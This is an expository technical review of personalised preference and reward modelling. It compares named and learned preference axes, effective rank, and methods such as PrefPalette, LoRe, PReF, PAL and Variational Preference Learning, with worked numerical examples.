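In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) looked for directions that people can understand. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that reconstructs its input from a few active features, on the differences between the embeddings of paired responses. For each of seven preference datasets, it learned 32 features, about four of which were active for a typical pair. A language model then described each feature in words, and another checked whether the description predicted when the feature was active. Finally, the researchers estimated how each feature affected people's choices, holding the difference in length constant.

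These short descriptions recovered about two-thirds of a conventional reward model's advantage over chance. The features averaged 0.672 on AUC, a ranking measure on which guessing scores 0.5, and the reward model averaged 0.766. In 60% of the cases the researchers checked, at least one active feature also agreed with the person's written explanation, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features.

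Many of the features don't correspond to expertise, informativeness or style. In Community Alignment, people tended to prefer practical steps to abstract advice about mindset, and disliked recommendations for out-of-the-way places. Participants in PRISM disliked both responses that declined to take a position on a controversial topic and responses that asserted a firm opinion.

Community Alignment also measured how much each feature's effect varied from person to person. The most divisive feature was whether a response used paragraphs or bulleted lists. Its effect had a standard deviation of 0.42 across people, compared with 0.22 for the next feature, whether a requested draft came as prose or as an outline. Most people preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. A designer guessing at the main differences between users could easily have left this feature out.

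Fitting each person's weight on that single feature, using up to 16 of their conversations, raised the AUC for predicting their other choices by at most 1.1%. So even the most divisive feature in the data did little for average accuracy, although it could matter a good deal to someone who dislikes lists.

The features also depend on the data. People on Reddit and on LMArena, a website where visitors compare answers from two language models, favoured informality, while participants in PRISM disliked it. Although participants in PRISM and Community Alignment were both told to start conversations about values, the PRISM features mostly concern tone and whether the model engages with the question, while those from Community Alignment concern the content of the advice. Movva and colleagues attribute this to the way each dataset's creators generated the responses. A list of axes drawn from one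 dataset may therefore have gaps that can't be found using that dataset alone.

The researchers chose 32 features because larger numbers gave more redundant features and little extra accuracy, so the figure is not a measurement of human taste. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) applies a similar technique inside a reward model, with features numbered past 60,000, far too many to interpret by hand. Automatic discovery can also miss dimensions, which is partly why *From Weights to Words* (2026) has language models condense the reasons people give for their choices into a few named ones.

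Blair and colleagues come closer to counting directions of disagreement, because they used votes by 1,462 identified participants in 11 datasets. For each dataset, they compressed the embeddings of the participants' own writing and of the statements they judged into a small number of learned directions. Accuracy rose as they allowed more directions and levelled off at 20. A general model that had seen no votes on the topic correctly predicted 68.6% of preferences, compared with 77.6% for models fitted to each dataset. They conclude that preferences have one part that carries over between topics and another that only votes on the topic can reveal. If a single political question needs about 20 directions, three axes for everything look too few, although political opinions may vary in more ways than tastes in writing, and an embedding may spread one attitude over several directions.

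### Could a few axes carry most of the variation?

Defenders of a short list can reply that most of these directions hardly matter. The example of ten equally weighted properties is unfavourable to a short list, and three good axes could give high coverage if a few large differences dominate people's tastes. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) bases its method on the assumption that user preferences lie in a low-dimensional space.

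The most direct support comes from Vodrahalli and colleagues, who asked GPT-4o to infer the reason for each of 18,319 choices from Chatbot Arena (later LMArena). This produced 4,469 differently worded preferences, which GPT-4o sorted into 230 categories. The researchers kept the 21 categories that appeared in at least 1% of the data, and these contained more than 89% of the original preferences. In a follow-up test, 50 people tried to explain other people's choices from a list of possible reasons, and picked "other reason(s)" only 8% of the time.

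The 89% is a share of the reasons that a language model inferred, although the paper describes it as a share of "preference variation across individuals". It does not measure how well 21 weights would predict anyone's choices. The categories are also broad. "Clarity" contains 474 of the original preferences, including situational awareness and visual imagery, so two users could both want clarity and disagree about which response has it. And the most common categories, such as clarity, thoroughness and accuracy, are things nearly everybody wants. They explain why one response beats another, which a shared reward model can already learn, but not necessarily why two people choose differently.

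In *SpeechCritic* (2026), people compared pairs of speech samples on five dimensions and overall. The five dimensions predicted the majority's overall preference about 92% of the time, and a simple sum did as well as a more flexible model. This is good evidence that a few named dimensions can account for a group's preference, though people who prefer a sample overall may also favour it on every dimension. It provides little evidence about individuals, because a majority vote hides most of their differences. For individual users, *PrefReward* (2026) reports that sets of five or ten preference labels gave weaker personalisation than a set of 41.

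Adding named axes does not always add coverage. Eldagla and colleagues assembled eleven concepts and found that their effective rank, a measure of how many independent directions a set spans, was only 3.48. The directions for safety and values were almost identical (cosine 0.98), and the five concepts related to quality spanned only about one and a half directions. *EXACT* (2026) notes similar overlaps in its own vocabulary, where "direct" and "concise" both encourage brevity. This overlap supports the case for fixed axes, since a long list of names may describe only a few real differences. Off-axis tastes may also be too weak to matter much. Eldagla and colleagues found no reliable benefit from per-user weights on PRISM or Community Alignment, though they could not rule out weaker preferences.

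Even if tastes vary in only a few directions, designers may not be able to name those directions in advance. Shenfeld and colleagues assume a low-dimensional space but still object to predefined reward functions, preferring to learn the functions from users' choices. Suppose all users differ along a single direction that is an equal mixture of ten properties. One learned axis could cover it completely, while three predefined axes that each measure one of the ten properties would do no better than they did for Carla.

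## Would a longer list of named axes be enough?

Carla cares equally about ten properties, but only three have an axis. The obvious fix is to name the other seven. Researchers have built much longer lists than the three axes of Personalized Soups, and some have drawn the axes from data instead of relying on the designer's guesses. The gains so far are smaller than the length of the lists would suggest, because named axes often overlap and properties are harder to measure than to name.

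### From three axes to ninety

*From 1,000,000 Users to Every User* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2025) introduces AlignX, a dataset of more than 1.3 million personalised preference examples that describes preferences on about 90 psychological and behavioural dimensions. A list this long rules out the Personalized Soups approach of training one policy per preference, because 90 two-sided axes would need 180 policies and allow about 10²⁷ combinations. AlignX instead supplies several kinds of description of a person, from which a model can infer that person's preferences.

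A longer list of named axes can increase the range of preferences a model could cover, but perhaps not by much. *PrefPalette* (Li, Sclar and colleagues, 2025) measured the gain from 19 named attributes. Nine describe style, such as formality, humour and directness. The other ten are the basic human values in psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as security, tradition and achievement.

For each attribute, the researchers had Llama 3 405B, a large open language model, rewrite Reddit comments at five levels of that attribute while keeping the meaning the same. Any two rewrites of a comment formed a training pair, and the researchers already knew which had more of the attribute. They then trained a separate small model to score each attribute, using the same Bradley–Terry loss that trains reward models.

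Another model predicts which of two comments a Reddit community voted higher. For each comment, it computes a weight for every attribute from the text and the attribute models' outputs. It uses these weights to combine the attribute models' internal representations, adds the result to its own representation of the text, and scores the sum. Humour can therefore count heavily in one discussion and hardly at all in another, which a single weight per user doesn't allow.

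| Attributes used | Average accuracy over 45 communities |
|---|---|
| None | 83.7% |
| Nine style attributes | 84.5% |
| Ten values | 84.4% |
| All 19 | 84.9% |

Using all 19 attributes adds 1.2 percentage points to accuracy. The two groups add 0.8 and 0.7 points separately, so their contributions partly overlap. Style matters more in some communities. In one about humour, the nine style attributes raised accuracy from 87.3% to 91.8%, while all 19 raised it only to 91.4%. The paper's headline 46.6% improvement over GPT-4o is relative to GPT-4o's score of 57.9%, and most of that improvement remains when the trained model uses no attributes.

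The attribute weights are always positive, so they show how much an attribute counts but not whether a community likes it. They can also make a weak relationship look important. Verbosity was one of the two most heavily weighted attributes in the AskHistorians community, yet its correlation with votes was only 0.12. Because PrefPalette models communities, we can learn little from its results about how two members of the same community differ. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their list is incomplete and mention technical accuracy and factual correctness as influences outside it.

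### Finding the axes first and naming them afterwards

A designer can also let training find the components of a reward model and name them later. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, did this with a mixture of experts, which consists of several small scoring functions (the experts) and a router that decides from the prompt how much each one counts:

r(x,y) = π₁(x) r₁(x,y) + … + π_K(x) r_K(x,y)

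Here r_k is the score from expert k, and π_k is the router's weight for it. With ordinary training, the router gave every expert nearly the same weight and the experts behaved much alike. Wang and colleagues added three terms to the training penalty. Two encourage the router to use few experts for any one prompt but all of them across the dataset, and the third encourages the experts' judgements to be uncorrelated.

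In a test with prompts from four subject areas, the model recovered all four without subject labels. On average, 84.8% of the prompts that most strongly activated an expert came from the area assigned to it, compared with 60.8% after ordinary training. Overall accuracy fell from 72.9% to 70.2%. The loss was smaller on a general dataset of about 700,000 preference pairs, where accuracy with 20 experts was 83.8% instead of 84.8%.

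A language model named each of those 20 experts by summarising the prompts routed to it. One expert's description is "asks to solve a competitive mathematics problem", which explains when the expert is active but not which responses it favours. The meaning of "concise" is clear, but a user could not tell from this description whether giving the expert more weight would lead to shorter or longer proofs.

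The separated experts were nevertheless easier to adapt. Wang and colleagues kept them fixed and adjusted only the router, using 50 examples of a single preference, such as humour or scientific rigour. They compared the result with ArmoRM, a reward model whose experts learned from labelled attributes. The figures are averages over seven preferences.

| Reward model | Accuracy before adapting | Accuracy after 50 examples |
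|---|---|---|
| Separated experts | 46.3% | 72.1% |
| Ordinary experts | 43.9% | 53.5% |
| ArmoRM | 42.2% | 42.9% |

The starting accuracies are below 50% because several of these preferences run against what most people choose. Most of the improvement came from reversing the predictions for those preferences. Accuracy rose from 30% to 81% for humour, but only from 79% to 84% for factual accuracy. On PersonalLLM, a benchmark of simulated individual users, the separated experts gained just 2.5 points, while the ordinary ones lost 0.7. ArmoRM's poor result shows that a model can have labelled attributes and still be hard to personalise. It does not prove that axes named in advance adapt badly, because ArmoRM also differs in size and training data.

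*From Weights to Words* looks for axes on which people could reasonably prefer either end, which is less true of clarity or accuracy. A language model sees two options and writes reasons for choosing each. It then condenses all the reasons into 10 or 15 axes with a description at both ends. One axis for moral dilemmas runs from "public" to "private", and one for wines runs from "non-floral" to "floral". The language model then compares options on each axis, and a regression finds the direction in the embedding space that best reproduces its judgements.

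These axes captured 14–17% of the variation between options for dilemmas, films and wines, but only 6% for AI responses. An equally long list of unnamed directions, chosen to capture as much variation as possible, would have captured about twice as much in the first three domains and seven times as much for AI responses. This suggests that differences between AI responses are unusually hard to describe in a short list of words. The 6% does not mean that the axes miss 94% of people's tastes, because much of the variation between two texts is irrelevant to anyone's choice.

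### How many axes does a list really contain?

The overlap between PrefPalette's two groups of attributes is a common problem. The eleven concepts that Eldagla and colleagues assembled have an effective rank of only 3.48, which means they spread out about as much as three or four independent axes would.

To compute the effective rank, write each axis as a vector and stack the vectors into a matrix. The matrix has singular values s₁, s₂ and so on, which measure how far the set extends in each of several perpendicular directions. Dividing each singular value by their total gives shares p₁, p₂ and so on, which add up to 1. Then

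effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

The formula gives n when the set extends equally far in n directions, and a result close to 1 when nearly all of the set lies along one direction. For two axes of equal length, the result depends only on the cosine c of the angle between them, because the singular values are proportional to √(1+c) and √(1−c).

| Cosine between two axes | Shares of the total | Effective rank |
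|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50%, 50% | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 63%, 37% | 1.93 |
| 0.9 | 81%, 19% | 1.62 |
| 0.98 | 91%, 9% | 1.36 |
| 1 | 100%, 0% | 1.00 |

Moderate overlap hardly lowers the effective rank, so eleven concepts must overlap heavily for it to be only 3.48. Choosing the names more carefully helps. When Eldagla and colleagues needed distinct tastes for their artificial users, they kept only one of five closely related concepts about quality and added six about style. The new list of twelve had an effective rank of 5.19, still less than half its length. A list of 90 names might contain 60 directions or six, and a designer has to measure the overlap to find out.

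Overlap also makes a user's profile harder to trust. Because the directions for "safety" and "values" were almost identical, a user with a weight of 1 on safety and 0 on values would make almost the same choices as one with the weights reversed. Fitting the model to those choices could produce either profile, so whether the user appeared to care about safety but not values, or the reverse, would be nearly arbitrary.

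### The same name can measure different things

Even a distinct axis depends on how the designer measures it. Eldagla and colleagues derived six concepts twice, once from each of two language models' examples, and the two versions matched much better for some concepts than for others. If responses differ equally in all directions, both versions of a concept would rank a share 1 − θ/π of response pairs the same way, where θ is the angle between the versions, calculated from their cosine.

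| Concept | Cosine between the two versions | Pairs ranked the same way |
|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 0.95 | 90% |
| Formatting | 0.93 | 88% |
| Diversity | 0.83 | 81% |
| Fluency | 0.78 | 78% |
| Confidence | 0.76 | 77% |
| Repetition | −0.248 | 42% |

The two versions of "repetition" would rank most pairs in opposite order, although the researchers read both sets of examples and found them correct. A user who asked for less repetition might get more of it, depending on which model had written the examples.

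The cosines may exaggerate the practical differences, because real responses do not vary equally in all directions. When Eldagla and colleagues fitted a shared reward direction to each half of their users, the two directions had a cosine of only 0.37, but the scores they produced correlated at 0.92. It is unclear whether the same holds for the concept axes. Eldagla and colleagues recommend that researchers report which model wrote the examples, or average over several models.

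PrefPalette's attribute models have the same weakness. They ranked held-out rewrites correctly at least 98% of the time, but Llama 3 405B wrote both the training and test examples. The result shows the small models learned Llama's idea of empathy or tradition, which may differ from a Reddit user's.

Measuring finer differences is harder still. Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Preference Representations*, built a benchmark called MRMBench to find out which properties a reward model's internal representation records. They leave the reward model unchanged and train a simple classifier on that representation to predict a response's grade on one axis. In the easy version, each axis has two grades, such as "basic" and "expert". The hard version has a third grade in between. These are the results for the reward model with the highest average on both versions:

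| Axis | Accuracy with two grades | Accuracy with three grades |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 90.9% | 87.3% |
| Helpfulness | 71.1% | 71.8% |
| Coherence | 69.9% | 68.6% |
| Correctness | 72.6% | 51.5% |
| Verbosity | 82.2% | 63.0% |
| Complexity | 91.1% | 59.6% |

Some decline is expected, because random guessing scores 50% with two equally common grades and 33% with three. The two-grade result for complexity may also be misleadingly high. Five other reward models scored exactly 90.9% on it, which suggests their classifiers gave nearly every response the same grade. But the three-grade results are still low. A classifier that grades complexity correctly for 60% of responses would poorly serve an undergraduate who wants something between a beginner's explanation and an expert's.

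An incomplete list of axes can also help a developer notice responses that it doesn't cover. Huo and colleagues suspected that the reward model's scores were unreliable for responses far from the typical examples on all six axes. When they skipped these responses while training a language model, its win rate against the untrained version rose from 57.3% to 62.5%, whereas skipping the same number at random lowered it to 54.3%.

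### What names are worth

The strongest argument for named axes is that users can correct them. Someone who chooses a Riesling over a Barolo might do so for the floral aroma, the sweetness or the price, and the choice alone does not show which. *From Weights to Words* shows the user a few possible inferences after each choice, such as that they love floral wines. In one version, the user confirms or removes each inference. In another, they can adjust it on a five-step scale from "prefer to skip" to "love".

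The answers are averaged into a stated profile s, with one number per axis. The method then looks for the user weights w that minimise

penalty for mispredicted choices + (λ/2)‖w‖² + (μ/2)‖w − s‖²

The λ term keeps all the weights small, and the μ term pulls them towards the user's stated profile. The profile has a strong influence when the user has made few choices. As choices accumulate, the first term grows and the choices count for more.

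Two pre-registered experiments, with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films, support this approach. The model predicted held-out choices better when restricted to the named axes than when restricted to random directions, and participants' corrections improved the predictions further. Participants also preferred the resulting profiles in direct comparisons. Neither experiment used AI responses, the domain where the named axes captured the least variation.

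Each additional named axis takes more work. PrefPalette needed 340,000 rewritten comments per attribute, or about 6.5 million for all 19, and the same procedure would need about 31 million for 90 attributes. Machine-written examples are much cheaper than human labels, but someone still has to check that they measure the named attribute.

A longer list also requires more data from each user, because every axis adds a weight to estimate. A typical PRISM participant made 19 comparisons, and countless different sets of 90 weights would fit them perfectly. Asking people for the weights directly would avoid this problem only if they were willing to adjust 90 settings and understood each name as the designer did. A more practical design might name only the few axes that people want to control. PrefPalette already keeps its full representation of the text alongside its 19 attributes, and a personalised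 model could learn the rest of a user's tastes from their choices without naming them.

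## How can a model learn its axes from users' choices?

A model can learn axes that nobody has named because people's disagreements follow patterns. If the users who choose long answers to one prompt also choose them for other prompts, one axis (in effect, length) and one weight per user can account for many choices. One family of methods fits the axes and the users' weights together, then combines them in a weighted sum. Another trains a neural network to infer a latent user variable from a person's past choices.

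### Fitting the axes and weights together

Barreto and colleagues call their version of the first approach a reward-feature model. They take a small pre-trained language model and replace its final layer with d outputs, each of which is a response's score on one axis. Each person who supplied training data gets a list of d weights.

The training data are ordinary preference pairs, each with an anonymous label for the person who made the choice. For each pair, let δ be the chosen response's axis scores minus the rejected response's. The penalty for user u is the Bradley–Terry penalty applied to that user's weighted sum:

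−log σ(w_u · δ)

Training reduces the loss by changing both the user's weights and the axis scores. The weights move in the direction of δ, and δ moves in the direction of the weights. Both changes are larger when the model gave the user's choice a low probability.

Suppose there is one axis, which doesn't measure anything in particular yet, and response A happens to score 0.2 higher on it than response B. Ana's weight on the axis starts at 0.5 and Ben's at −0.5, so the model gives Ana a 52.5% chance of choosing A and Ben a 52.5% chance of choosing B. Ana then chooses A and Ben chooses B. The table shows one training step for each choice, treating A's lead over B as a number that training can adjust directly.

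| | Ana's weight | Ben's weight | A's lead on the axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.20 |
| After Ana chooses A | 0.60 | −0.50 | 0.44 |
| After Ben chooses B | 0.60 | −0.69 | 0.66 |

The model now gives Ana's choice a probability of 60% and Ben's 61%. In a shared model, Ana's choice would raise A's score relative to B's and Ben's would lower it. Here both choices increase A's lead over B on the axis, because Ben's weight is negative. Their choices are therefore evidence for the same axis, even though Ana and Ben disagree about which response is better.

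In a real model, the same parameters compute the axis scores of every response, so each training step also affects similar responses to other prompts. Over many users, the axes come to measure whatever best accounts for the differences in people's choices. A learned axis can therefore be more complicated than a named one. For example, a weighted sum of length and technicality couldn't represent David's preference for long technical answers and short simple ones. A learned axis could measure how well an answer's length suits its technicality, if enough training users share his taste.

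A model with too few axes would have to lump different tastes together. But Barreto and colleagues warn that a model with too many may turn into a separate reward model for each training user. It would then fit those users well but be of little use for anyone else.

### Adding a new user

A new user's d weights come from a logistic regression on that user's choices, with the axes frozen. This problem is convex, so any minimum the search finds is the best one. The earlier stage, which learns the axes and users' weights together, has no such guarantee because it multiplies these two sets of unknowns.

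The regression can still overfit when a user has made only a few choices. Suppose a new user makes three choices on a one-axis model and each time picks the response that scores 1 higher. A larger weight always fits these choices slightly better, so the best fit is an infinite weight, which predicts that the user will always pick the higher-scoring response. Shenfeld and colleagues prevent this by adding a penalty on large weights, (β/2)‖w‖². With β = 1, the weight is about 0.88, which gives a 71% chance that the user picks the higher-scoring response the next time two responses differ by 1. After 30 such choices, the weight would be about 2.43 and the chance would be 92%.

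The fitted weights can then steer a language model just as weights on named axes can. Bose and colleagues suggest training one policy for each learned axis and mixing the policies according to the user's weights. The user never has to state those weights. A developer can also add hand-built axes, such as safety or factual accuracy, to the learned ones.

### LoRe: weights that sum to one

LoRe, the method of Bose and colleagues, follows the same two stages with fewer parameters to learn. In their experiments, a frozen reward model turns each prompt and response into an embedding e of 4,096 numbers, and the axis scores are a linear function of it:

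φ(x,y) = A e(x,y)

With ten axes, the matrix A has 40,960 entries, far fewer than the billions of parameters in a language model. LoRe averages the penalty over each user's choices before adding up the users, so people who made hundreds of choices do not dominate the axes.

Its main departure from the reward-feature model is that the weights must be zero or more and sum to one. With a single axis, everyone's weight is therefore 1, and all users share the same model. Even without the sum-to-one rule, a single axis could not predict both that Ana prefers A and that Ben prefers B. The model predicts a preference for A only when the user's weight times A's lead is positive, and A's lead is the same for both users, so Ana's and Ben's weights would need opposite signs. The rule against negative weights prevents this.

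A second axis solves the problem if it scores responses opposite to the first. A user with weights a and 1 − a then has a net weight of a − (1 − a) = 2a − 1 on the original property, which is positive when a is above one half and negative when it is below. Eldagla and colleagues saw this effect in their test with artificial users, where adding a second axis helped as much as allowing negative weights.

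Requiring non-negative weights adds one axis in total, rather than one for each property. Two properties that users may like or dislike need three axes, because three arrows pointing 120° apart can be mixed in non-negative amounts to point anywhere in a plane. In general, n properties need n + 1 axes. Barreto and colleagues describe the constraint as a slight restriction, which seems right as long as training arranges the axes well.

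Bose and colleagues' method requires each user's weights to be non-negative and sum to one, but their tests on simulated users could not show the drawback of this constraint. They built each simulated user's taste as a mixture of ten existing reward models, with mixing weights under the same constraint, so no simulated user wanted the opposite of what one of the reward models favoured.

### PReF: factorising a table of choices

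Shenfeld and colleagues arrive at nearly the same model from a different direction. Their method, PReF (Personalization via Reward Factorization), starts from a table with a row for each user and a column for each response pair. A cell contains 1 if the user chose the first response and 0 if the user chose the second. If a few axes explain people's tastes, the table P of choice probabilities behind these ones and zeros has a simple structure:

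P = σ(ΛᵀΦ)

Here Λ holds every user's weights, Φ holds every pair's differences on the axes, and σ applies to each cell. A table of 1,000 users and 5,000 pairs has five million cells, but with six axes Λ and Φ together have only 36,000 numbers. PReF uses a neural network to compute the axis scores, so it can also score responses outside the table.

Fitting Λ and Φ from random starting values gives unstable results. PReF therefore starts with a singular value decomposition of the observed choices, which finds the patterns that account for most of the variation in a table. It then refines the result with the Bradley–Terry penalty and a penalty on large user weights. Without the decomposition, accuracy varied much more between training runs, especially for new users.

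The table needs several users to judge the same pairs, and PRISM has almost no such overlap. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore had a language model play the users, which gave 50 judgements per prompt. On these data, using more than six axes helped little when each new user supplied 40 choices. The six axes may reflect how the language model plays different people more than how real people differ.

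The factorisation also shows why learned axes are hard to interpret. For example, Ana and Ben's original weights are on length and informality, but those two axes could be replaced with their sum and their difference.

| User | Weights on length and informality | Weights on sum and difference |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | (1, 0.2) | (0.6, 0.4) |
| Ben | (−0.8, 0.6) | (−0.1, −0.7) |

Both versions give every response the same reward. For Ana, 0.6 × (length + informality) + 0.4 × (length − informality) equals 1 × length + 0.2 × informality, so we cannot tell from the choices which pair of axes is the true one. The same is true of any number of axes, as long as the weights change to match. Barreto and colleagues suggest reading each learned axis as a criterion that people use, but training could just as well have produced a blend of several criteria.

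Shenfeld and colleagues had GPT-4 name their axes afterwards by reading the responses that scored highest and lowest on each. The names included "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness", which closely resemble attributes the researchers had used to create their simulated users. This is encouraging, but the names describe one convenient choice of axes among many equivalent ones.

### PAL: ideal points and prototypes

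Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, describe a user by an ideal point, the position of the response that the user would like best. They argue that human preferences are more complex than any axes a designer specifies, and learn both the space and the users' positions in it from choices. Each user's ideal point a_u is a mixture of K learned prototypes:

a_u = w₁p₁ + … + w_Kp_K

The weights are again non-negative and sum to one. In the first of the paper's two versions, a small neural network f maps responses and ideal points into a common space, and the reward falls with the squared distance between them:

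r_u(x,y) = −‖f(x,y) − f(a_u)‖²

Training adjusts the network, the prototypes and the users' weights together. For a new user, the network and prototypes stay fixed and only the K weights need fitting. Before the user has made any choices, the model can use the average of the training users' weights. More prototypes can describe more kinds of user, but they require more choices from each new user.

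The distance lets a user prefer the middle of a scale. An undergraduate whose ideal is level 3 expertise gives a response at level p the reward −(p − 3)², which equals 6p − p² − 9. The constant 9 doesn't affect comparisons between responses, so the reward is effectively a weighted sum with a weight of 6 on p and −1 on p². For an ideal at level a, the weight on p is 2a and the weight on p² is still −1. An ideal-point model is thus a weighted sum with one extra axis on which all users have the same weight. A reward-feature model could learn that axis too, which may help explain why Blair and colleagues found almost no difference between distances and products on real votes.

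Mixing prototypes has a drawback that LoRe's constraint lacks. If the prototypes are at levels 2 and 5 and the network leaves positions unchanged, mixtures can reach any ideal between 2 and 5, but none outside that range. A complete beginner whose ideal is level 1 is placed at level 2 at best, so the model wrongly ranks level 2 responses above level 1 ones. PAL's prototypes have to surround every user because its rankings depend on the user's position, whereas LoRe's depend only on the direction of the user's mixture.

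In the second version, the user's ideal point depends on the prompt, because each prototype is a function from prompts to positions. The reward is the product of the response's position and that ideal point. A prototype can then represent a preference for jokes in stories and against them in bug reports. As Bose and colleagues point out, this version is mathematically a special case of their weighted sum.

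### Inferring a latent user variable

Variational Preference Learning, by Poddar and colleagues, learns a general procedure for turning a few of a user's choices into a description of that user, which it uses to predict their next choice. It stores no weights for individual users.

1. A pre-trained language model turns each prompt and response from the user's past choices into an embedding.
2. A small network, the encoder, takes the two embeddings of each past pair, together with a record of which response the user chose, and produces a vector for that pair.
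3. An attention layer combines these vectors into one summary. Attention is a kind of averaging in which the network computes how much each item counts, and it works for two choices as well as for eight.
4. From the summary, the encoder outputs a mean and a variance for each component of the latent user variable z. Few or contradictory choices should produce a large variance.
5. The system draws a value of z from this distribution.
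6. A second network takes z and the embedding of a new response and outputs the score r(x,y,z). The difference between two such scores goes into the Bradley–Terry formula as usual.

During training, Poddar and colleagues repeated each comparison four or eight times, each time with a different selection of the same user's past choices, so the encoder had to identify a user from whichever choices it received.

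### The two terms of the objective

Ideally, training would maximise the probability of the observed choices, averaged over every possible value of z. That average is impractical to compute. Variational methods instead maximise a quantity that is never larger than its logarithm and is easier to estimate:

E[log P(choice | A, B, z)] − KL(q(z | past choices) ‖ p(z))

The first term rewards good predictions by rising when the values of z make the user's actual choice more probable. E means the average over values of z drawn from q, the distribution the encoder outputs for this user.

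The second term charges the encoder for what it asserts about the user. Here p(z) is the prior, the distribution of z before seeing any choices, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far q departs from it. For a single component with mean μ and standard deviation s, and a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, it equals

½(μ² + s² − 1 − ln s²)

If the encoder outputs the prior itself, the penalty is zero. Moving the mean to 1.5 raises the penalty to about 1.13, and halving the standard deviation as well raises it to 1.44. Raising the probability of a choice from 50% to 90% improves the first term by 0.59. Distinguishing users therefore improves the objective only when better predictions improve the first term by more than the penalty increases. If they never do, z carries no information, which is called posterior collapse.

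Without the penalty, the encoder could give each training user an exact, isolated code. A new user's code might then fall into a gap where the reward network had never been trained. The penalty keeps the codes close together, and the random draws in step 5 train the reward network on the values in between.

The encoder adapts to a new user in one pass, without any fitting, but it may not make full use of a longer history. Shenfeld and colleagues, who developed PReF, compared the methods on simulated users who had given 5, 10 or 20 answers. PReF scored 77%, 83% and 85%, while Variational Preference Learning scored 78%, 80% and 80%. (The paper's text calls the measure AUC, but its table calls it a win rate.) Although the developers were testing their own method, they gave each method the same number of tuning runs. A plausible explanation for the results is that a regression refines its estimate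 with every answer, while an encoder's systematic errors remain.

### Putting users on one scale

Scores from a Bradley–Terry model have no natural unit. For a user with consistent tastes, even scaling up the scores barely changes the predicted choices, because a gap of 5 between two scores already means a 99.3% chance of the preferred choice and a gap of 10 means 99.995%. The learned rewards for one value of z can therefore be many times larger than those for another.

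This does no harm when predicting a single user's choices. It becomes a problem when developers train one policy to serve every value of z, because the users with the largest rewards dominate the training. Poddar and colleagues replace each raw score with the average probability that the response beats a set of comparison responses, given z:

scaled reward of A = average over B of P(A chosen over B | z)

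The scaled score is a Borda count for one user, and it always lies between 0 and 1. Suppose three responses have raw scores of 10, 5 and 0 for one user, and 2, 1 and 0 for another. The first user's range is five times as wide as the second's. After scaling, the first user's scores are about 0.997, 0.5 and 0.003 and the second's are 0.81, 0.5 and 0.19, so the first range is only 1.6 times as wide. Scaling raised success rates when a simulated agent had to navigate a maze to each user's preferred goal. Poddar and colleagues did not train personalised policies for language models, so the benefit of scaling there is untested.

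### Choosing informative questions

Some questions don't help a model tell users apart. In a small artificial dataset that Poddar and colleagues built, two types of user both like birds best and rabbits least, but one prefers dogs to cats and the other cats to dogs. Both types would choose birds over rabbits, but a single choice between cats and dogs shows which type a user is.

The method automatically chooses the set of questions whose answers have the greatest mutual information with z, which is how much the answers would reduce uncertainty about z on average. It samples many candidate sets and runs the encoder on every possible pattern of answers to each. A set of eight questions has 2⁸ = 256 patterns, which the calculation treats as equally likely. The search runs once, after training, and every new user gets the chosen set. In a simulated control task, questions chosen this way needed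 half as many answers as random ones to reach the same performance.

PReF chooses each question based on the user's previous answers. It keeps a matrix H that records how much those answers have revealed about each direction in the space of axes, and measures the uncertainty about a new pair as √(δᵀH⁻¹δ). Suppose a user has answered ten questions in which the responses differed only in length, by one unit, and the answers were evenly split. With β = 1, the uncertainty about another such question is 0.53, compared with 1 for a question about informality. PReF would therefore ask about informality next, and would have a language model write two responses that differ in informality. In the paper's simulations, 15 questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones.

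### The original tests of Variational Preference Learning

Poddar and colleagues tested their method on two datasets of simulated users, UF-P-2 and UF-P-4, made from UltraFeedback's ratings. Each user judges responses by a single attribute. UF-P-2 contains the pairs on which the helpfulness and honesty users described earlier disagree, and UF-P-4 adds users for instruction-following and truthfulness. UF-P-4 leaves out each user's ties and the pairs on which all four users agree, but two or three users may still agree on a pair.

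| Test set | Types of user | Pairs per user | Shared model | Variational Preference Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UF-P-2 | 2 | about 4,000 | 49.8% | 74.8% |
| UF-P-4 | 4 | about 7,500 | 53.5% | 61.5% |

These 2024 results, obtained with GPT-2, a small and already old language model, showed that a reward model could infer a user's type from a few choices. The larger Llama 2 gave a similar result on UF-P-2 in a single run, 76.4% against 47.2%. The method still beat the shared model when a quarter of the past choices were flipped at random to simulate careless users.

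Predicting users' choices was much harder with four types of user than with two. For comparison, Poddar and colleagues trained an ordinary reward model on only the honesty user of UF-P-4, and it predicted 77.0% of that user's choices. If the other three users are about as predictable, the latent variable gave only around a third of the improvement that knowing each user's type could give. One reason may be that past choices do little to identify a user when several users agree on them.

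Neither test provides much evidence about coverage. The users represent two or four attributes that GPT-4 had already rated, so a model with those attributes as fixed axes would cover them completely. On UF-P-2, a single axis from "more honest" to "more helpful" would be enough, with a positive weight for one user and a negative weight for the other. The tests also used the same types of user for training and evaluation. Barreto and colleagues' weighted sum did equally well on UF-P-4, scoring 61.6%.

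Simulated tests of the other methods have the same weakness. Shenfeld and colleagues gave each of 84 users two traits from a list of seven attributes, such as a preference for long or short answers. Chen and colleagues gave each user one of up to six interests, including art, mathematics and sport, and their model's accuracy approached 100% once it had as many prototypes as there were interests. These experiments show that training can recover a short list that the researchers wrote themselves. Poddar and colleagues name the lack of large, realistic datasets as a key limitation of their work.

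### What a trained model still cannot express

The number of axes is fixed once training ends, so adapting to a new user cannot add another. If part of that user's taste lies outside the learned axes, the user's coverage is below 100%, and the ceiling of 1 − θ/π applies as it does to named axes. Learned axes should usually leave a smaller gap, because training fits them to the differences that matter most among the training users.

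The gap will be larger for people who differ from those users in new ways. Suppose everyone in the training data values accuracy and politeness equally. One axis that adds the two together explains all their choices, so separating them wouldn't improve the model's fit. A new user who cares only about accuracy then faces the same 75% ceiling as someone who wants warmth from an axis that mixes it with humour. Training is also less likely to produce axes for rare tastes, because it reduces the average penalty, and an axis that matters to one user in a thousand barely changes that average.

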